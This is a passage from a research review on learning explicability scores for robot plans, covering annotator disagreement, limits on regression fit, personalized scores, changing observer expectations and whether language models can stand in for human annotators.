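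A sequence labeler could work across domains only if it used features that exist in all of them. Such features could include whether an action shortens the remaining plan, undoes an earlier action or returns the robot to a previous state. The rule that supplied the rover labels already used the first of these, and a planner can compute that feature for any domain that has a written model.

A general-purpose language model would be another useful baseline, because it can read a description of any domain. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether an observer would find a robot's behavior explicable. They used five domains, including package delivery and search and rescue, with 20 human participants for each. Both models did very well on plain descriptions but failed when the researchers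 added irrelevant or inconsistent details. Those models date from 2023, so the failures may not apply to current ones. The study also has only one explicability situation per domain, so it can't show whether a model ranks several plans in the order people would.

### What to expect from robot reward models

Researchers have run tests of this kind on reward models for robot arms. These models score videos of a robot by how well it is doing its task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. They tested it on 976 new trajectories from six types of robot (counting human hands), three of which were not in the training data. Its τ for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task was 0.64 (the paper's text gives 0.66).

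On another new dataset, of robot failures and corrections, τ was 0.44 without further training and 0.80 after training on it. If explicability scores behave similarly, a score learned in other domains would be a reasonable starting point, and labels from the new domain would improve it considerably. But the further training used a dataset of about 11,000 trajectories, far more than the few dozen plans in explicability studies.

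Two of Liang and colleagues' comparisons suggest that transfer depends on having failed attempts in the training data and on the pretrained vision-language model. τ on the new trajectories fell from 0.64 to 0.54 when they left out the failed attempts, and to 0.01 when they replaced the model with a smaller network that lacked this pretraining. The explicability studies trained their labelers and regressions from scratch, and the block-tower set may have contained very few odd plans.

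Ranking attempts by success is also easier than ranking plans by explicability. In explicability studies, nearly every plan reaches its goal, so a model that recognized only success would rate them all about the same. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, provide a closer comparison because they checked three reward models against human scores that also reflected how well the robot carried out the task. The models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as the human scores for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would get 50%. If no pairs tie, these figures correspond to a τ of about 0.44 to 0.54 for picking up and placing objects and 0.04 to 0.24 for using tools.

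In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl the robot was told to avoid. All three models kept raising the reward as the lid moved toward the table. An explicability score has to detect when a robot makes progress in a way people find wrong.

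## Do learned scores carry over from one annotator to another?

A robot that uses a learned score will usually work among people who did not supply its training labels. If these people expect different behavior from the robot than the annotators did, the score can be wrong for them even if it predicts the annotators' judgments well. Most of the studies refer to "the human" as if there were only one. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, every training label comes from a single labeling function, so two people who label the same plan differently can't both be right.

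### Eight questions for 20 drivers

The best record of disagreement between annotators is the questionnaire from Kulkarni and colleagues' simulated car experiment. The 20 drivers who scored the training plans also answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave. Kulkarni and colleagues used the majority answers to build the human's model of the robot, but left out the two questions that split the drivers almost evenly.

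| | Question | Answers | In the human's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep to the center of the lane except when changing lanes? | 16 yes, 4 no | Yes |
| 2 | Signal before changing lanes? | 20 yes, 0 no | Yes |
| 3 | Signal when starting to swerve from the center of the lane? | 9 yes, 11 no | No |
| 4 | Signal when turning at a four-way stop? | 18 yes, 2 no | Yes |
| 5 | Slow down when swerving off the center? | 15 yes, 5 no | Yes |
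| 6 | Slow down for an obstacle ahead in the lane? | 17 yes, 3 no | Yes |
| 7 | Move over for a parked emergency vehicle automatically, or whenever possible? | 9 automatically, 11 whenever possible | No |
| 8 | At a four-way stop, wait until the intersection is clear, or cross in turn? | 15 wait, 5 cross in turn | Yes, as crossing in turn |

The majority answers became fixed rules. Because 16 drivers wanted the car to keep to the center of its lane, the car in the human's model can't accelerate or slow down while squeezing left or right. Four drivers disagreed, but the rule is as strict as the one about signaling before a lane change, which all 20 supported.

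The resulting model may not describe many actual drivers. The 20 drivers gave a total of 19 minority answers to the six questions in the model. Depending on how those answers were distributed, between one and 15 drivers agreed with the majority on all six questions. If the published tally for question 8 is right, the model contains the minority answer to that question, so at most five drivers, and possibly none, agreed with all six of its rules.

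Leaving a divided question out of the model still favors one answer. If signaling has any cost and no rule requires it, the expected plan will not include a signal when the car swerves. That matches the 11 drivers who answered no to question 3, but not the nine who answered yes. A designer could instead keep two versions of the human's model, one with a signaling rule and one without, compute a score with each, and weight the scores by 9/20 and 11/20, respectively.

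Twenty drivers are also too few to establish what drivers in general expect. For a 15–5 split, the 95% confidence interval for the majority's share runs from about 51% to 91%, and for an 11–9 split, from about 32% to 77%. The scores that ten people later gave the test plans might have shown whether the model suits other drivers, but Kulkarni and colleagues don't report whether any of the ten were among the original 20.

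### How disagreement limits the fit

As noted earlier, disagreement limits the R² of a regression that predicts one score per plan. The best single prediction is the average of the plan's scores, and even a perfect model can't account for the variation around that average. This gives a ceiling:

R² ≤ 1 − (variation within plans) / (total variation)

Variation within plans is the sum of squared differences between each score and its plan's average. Total variation is the same sum with the overall average in place of the plan's.

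Suppose four people give plan A scores of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and plan B scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The plan averages are 0.875 and 0.375. Every score is 0.125 away from its plan's average, so the variation within plans is 8 × 0.125² = 0.125. The total variation is 0.625. A model that uses only the plan therefore can't have an R² above 1 − 0.125/0.625 = 0.80 on these scores, even though no two people differ by more than one action in four on the same plan.

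For the car plans, Kulkarni and colleagues report an R² of about 0.90 with four raters per plan. Either the raters agreed closely, so that differences between scores for the same plan made up no more than about 10% of the variation, or the scores were averaged before R² was calculated. The 159 training samples match the number of individual scores, which suggests that the scores were not averaged and the raters agreed closely. This is an inference from the published figures, since the paper does not discuss how disagreement between raters limits R².

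An R² of 0.90 would require the raters to agree very closely. Suppose every plan has four actions, three raters give the same score, and the fourth objects to one more action than the others. An R² of 0.90 is then possible only if the standard deviation of all the scores is at least 0.35, and the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5. With eight-action plans, a standard deviation of 0.175 would be enough. The training plans included both explicable and inexplicable behavior, so the scores may have varied that much.

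If the researchers averaged the scores, the 0.90 measures how well the model predicts average scores rather than individual ones. In the example with plans A and B, a model could predict both averages perfectly, with an R² of 1, and still account for only 80% of the variation in individual scores. Such a model would predict a group's average score for a plan better than it would predict the next person's score.

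### How often do annotators agree?

Neither Kulkarni and colleagues nor Hanni and Zhang report a direct measure of agreement between annotators, which would settle whether scores carry over. Zhang and colleagues calculated an alpha, but it compares people's action labels with their own overall ratings, so it doesn't measure agreement between people.

The simplest measure, the percentage of actions that two people label the same way, can be misleading because most actions are explicable. If two annotators each call 90% of actions explicable but choose them at random, they will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

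κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these annotators agreed on 88% of the actions, κ would be 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Verma and colleagues' study provides some indirect evidence. In every domain, at least 69% of participants gave the intended answer when asked whether an observer would find a robot's plan explicable. If exactly 69% do so, two randomly chosen people agree only 57% of the time. If 90% do, they agree 82% of the time. These participants first read a definition of explicability, and one question stated which route the observer expected. People relying on their own expectations would probably agree less.

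### One score for everyone or one for each person

Researchers can deal with disagreement in three main ways, which differ in how many labels they need.

| Approach | Labels needed | Tried for explicability? |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | Fewest, because every judgment trains the same model | Yes |
| A separate score for each person | Most, because each person has to judge enough plans to train a whole model | Apparently not |
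| A shared score with personal adjustments | The shared data and a few judgments from each new person | Apparently not |

Kulkarni and colleagues pooled all their drivers' scores. Pooling works well when people mostly agree, but it hides the difference between a plan that everyone finds half odd and one that half of the people find entirely odd and the rest find normal, since both average 0.5. The second plan might be fine for one coworker and alarming for another, and the robot can't tell from the average that it needs to know which coworker is watching.

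A sequence labeler hides minority judgments more completely. If 60% of annotators call an action explicable in a given situation and the neighboring labels don't matter, the most probable label is "explicable", and the other 40% of judgments have no effect on the plan's score. A reward fitted to choices between motions doesn't distinguish disagreement among annotators from uncertainty within each one. Of the 14 people whose answers Gong and Zhang kept, 12 expected the car to brake well on sleet. If those 12 choose a braking segment and the other two choose the alternative, the fitted difference in surrogate reward is log(12/2), or about 1.8. The difference would be the same if each of the 14 was unsure and chose braking six times out of seven.

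Separate scores avoid these problems but need much more data. In Kulkarni and colleagues' study, each driver judged at most eight plans. With eight plans, three distances unrelated to a person's scores would still account for 3/7, or 43%, of the variation in those scores on average, so a good fit would be weak evidence that the distances matter. Having every driver judge all 40 plans would have required 800 scores instead of 159.

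A shared score with personal adjustments needs fewer labels from each person. The simplest adjustment is for leniency:

predicted score = shared prediction + b

where b is positive for a lenient person and negative for a strict one. Because the first few judgments are noisy, a program should only partly trust them. A standard estimate multiplies the person's average difference from the shared prediction by n / (n + k). Here n is the number of plans the person has judged, and k is the noise in one judgment divided by how much leniency varies between people, with both measured as variances. Suppose k is 2 and a new user scores two plans 0.2 lower than predicted on average. The estimate of b is then −0.1. After eight plans with the same average difference, it is −0.16.

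This adjustment would improve the fit, and could raise it above the ceiling, because the model uses information about the person as well as the plan. But it would not change which plan the robot picks. If b lowers every plan's score by 0.1, the penalty for inexplicable behavior rises equally for all plans. To change the robot's choice, the adjustment has to affect how much particular faults matter, such as by giving more weight to late signals for one driver and to swerving for another. Fitting that kind of adjustment requires judgments of plans with different faults.

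A designer could instead use the questionnaire, asking each new user only questions 3 and 7, where drivers disagreed most, and choosing one of four versions of the human's model based on the answers. Two answers per person are far easier to collect than dozens of scored plans.

### Expectations that change while people watch

One person's judgments can also change during a task. Someone who sees a robot avoid a fire may come to expect further detours. In *Active Explicable Planning for Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang (2021) proposed a planner that predicts such changes. The longer paper that introduced the taxi experiment develops the method further.

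The planner starts with a list of models the observer might have of the robot. A designer who identifies k facts that people might get wrong, such as whether the robot minds heat, gets 2ᵏ possible models. The planner gives each model a probability, which represents the observer's belief. After every action, it shifts the probability toward models in which that action would be a sensible first step from the current state. The score of a plan with T actions is

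score = (1/T) · Σₜ Σ_M P(action t begins an expected plan | M) · bₜ(M)

where bₜ(M) is the probability of model M just before the observer sees action t.

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.8 to "the robot ignores heat" and 0.2 to "the robot avoids heat". The robot begins by going the cooler way, which has a probability of 0.1 under the first model and 0.7 under the second. The score for this action is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot avoids heat rises to 0.14/0.22, or about 0.64. The next action is a detour around the flames, which has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.8 under the same two models. Its score is about 0.53, but it would have been 0.20 if the observer's beliefs had stayed fixed. These numbers are invented. Hanni and Zhang's update also has an extra step, in which the observer combines the old belief with the model that the latest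 action suggests.

In a simulation with blocks, Hanni and Zhang used four such facts and therefore 16 models. Over ten consecutive problems, the simulated observer's belief moved toward the true robot model, but slowly, because most of the models could have produced the same actions. Hanni and Zhang also compared plans on four problems. In three, the active explicable plan had the same cost and score as the optimal plan. In the fourth, it had the same cost but scored 0.437, compared with 0.388 for the optimal plan. The plans based on fixed expectations cost more in all four problems and had lower scores, so in this small test the new method mainly avoided unnecessary costs.

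The experiment in *Active Explicable Planning for Human-Robot Teaming* had 45 online participants, 15 for each type of plan. They watched a robot collect colored objects of different values. They knew that crossing each cell of the map cost the robot between 0.1 and 0.7, but not the exact amount. After every action, they estimated this cost and predicted the robot's remaining actions.

| Plan | Cost to the robot | Participants' cost estimates |
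|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 18.2 | Stayed roughly flat |
| Explicable, with fixed expectations | 29.4 | Stayed roughly flat |
| Active explicable | 21 | Rose as they watched |

At every step, the active explicable plan was also closer than the other two to what participants predicted. Its plan cost was about 15% higher than the optimal plan's, while the cost of the plan based on fixed expectations was about 62% higher. Hanni and Zhang also asked participants whether each action was explicable, but they do not report the answers. The evidence that the plan was explicable therefore comes from participants' predictions on one map, with 15 people per plan.

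The flat estimates show that watching alone doesn't necessarily change people's beliefs. They need to see actions that distinguish one explanation from another. Repeated viewing could also affect the labels, because a driver judging an eighth plan in Kulkarni and colleagues' study had already watched the car seven times and might have learned what to expect from it. If every driver had seen the plans in the same order, the later plans might have received higher scores for that reason alone. Randomizing the order and comparing early scores with late ones would reveal this drift.

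### What familiarity can and can't change

A designer could skip the learned score if people simply got used to whatever a robot does. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested how far this happens. Online participants saw pictures of a two-armed robot about to reach for a bottle, imagined the motion, and then picked the one they expected from three videos. They did this before and after watching the robot reach for bottles in 13 positions.

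With a fairly natural motion, the share of correct choices rose from 62% to 77%. With a less natural one, in which the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, the share rose from 34% to 48%. When the natural motion was among the options in the second experiment, 48% of participants still chose it after training, and 43% chose the motion they had been watching. Showing people 21 or 29 examples did not help further.

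What people learned also transferred poorly to new situations. After training on the natural motion, participants were right 84% of the time about situations they had seen, but did not improve on bottle positions at the edge of the table that were missing from the examples. A score learned from newcomers may therefore underestimate how expected a robot's routine motions will look to an experienced coworker, but still be fairly accurate for unusual situations.

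Familiarity also changed where people stood. In a further test with 16 people, participants stood about seven inches closer to the robot after watching it, and half ended up close enough for the arm to hit them. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

### Can a language model replace annotators?

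A language model could label thousands of plans cheaply, but it would have to judge them with an observer's gaps in knowledge. Verma and colleagues give the example of a Fetch robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. People who don't know this may find both actions pointless. A language model that has the robot's manual in its training data might correctly call them sensible, but that label wouldn't match those people's judgment.

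GPT-4 failed Verma and colleagues' 2024 tests once they altered the prompts. That model is long outdated, but the two alterations are still useful because neither should confuse a careful reader. One added irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot saying it was not legible, and GPT-4's accuracy fell for all the traits they tested. The other stated that the observer could not see the robot, which made "Can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got only one of 20 cases right. When 20 people watched a video of the robot blurred beyond recognition, 75% answered "Can't say".

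In a third, less fair test, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question ten times, and it kept switching between yes and no. They had set its temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to the maximum of 2. Switching at that setting doesn't show that the model would be inconsistent in normal use.

*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) repeats three studies of human judgments with language models as the participants. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two of the studies. In the third, where people judged the same behavior by a human or by a robot, almost none of the correlations were significant. Explicability depends on this distinction between humans and robots, because people may expect different things of robots than of each other.

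Later work has mostly tested language models on related tasks. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and concluded that the model did not simulate their behavior accurately. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) notes that earlier studies of simulated participants found overly positive answers, sensitivity to wording, and difficulty predicting individuals. A constant positive bias would not change how a robot's plans rank. Difficulty predicting individuals is more serious, because a model that predicts only the average response has the same limits as a pooled score.

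In *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025), language models' simulated ratings of charts matched people's ratings better when experts had been more confident about the results beforehand. If the same holds for robots, language models would be most reliable when a designer could already guess what people expect. The paper recommends using simulation to supplement user studies, not replace them.

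Recent models that judge robots from images can still make errors when given irrelevant or false text. In an example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a robot was supposed to pass a pen from its left arm to its right, but the right arm never took it. A Qwen model correctly classified the attempt as a failure from the images alone, but classified it as a success when the researchers added a false log entry reporting success. A designer who uses such a model to judge explicability should probably give it only what the observer can see and leave out the robot's internal action names.

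Newer benchmarks also tend to measure something other than whether people would expect a robot's action. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026), which covers models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, evaluates whether the action is reasonable in its context. Crouching before driving is reasonable for a Fetch robot, but many people would not expect it. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of Verma and colleagues' explicability tests on current models.

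A useful new test would compare how well the language model agrees with each person and how well people agree with each other on the same plans. If two people have a kappa of 0.4 with each other and the model has a kappa of 0.4 with each of them, its labels predict the next person's labels about as well as another annotator's would. If the two people have a kappa of 0.8 instead, a model with a kappa of 0.4 is a poor substitute for another annotator. The test needs at least two people to label every plan, and their labels would also show how much any pooled score can explain.
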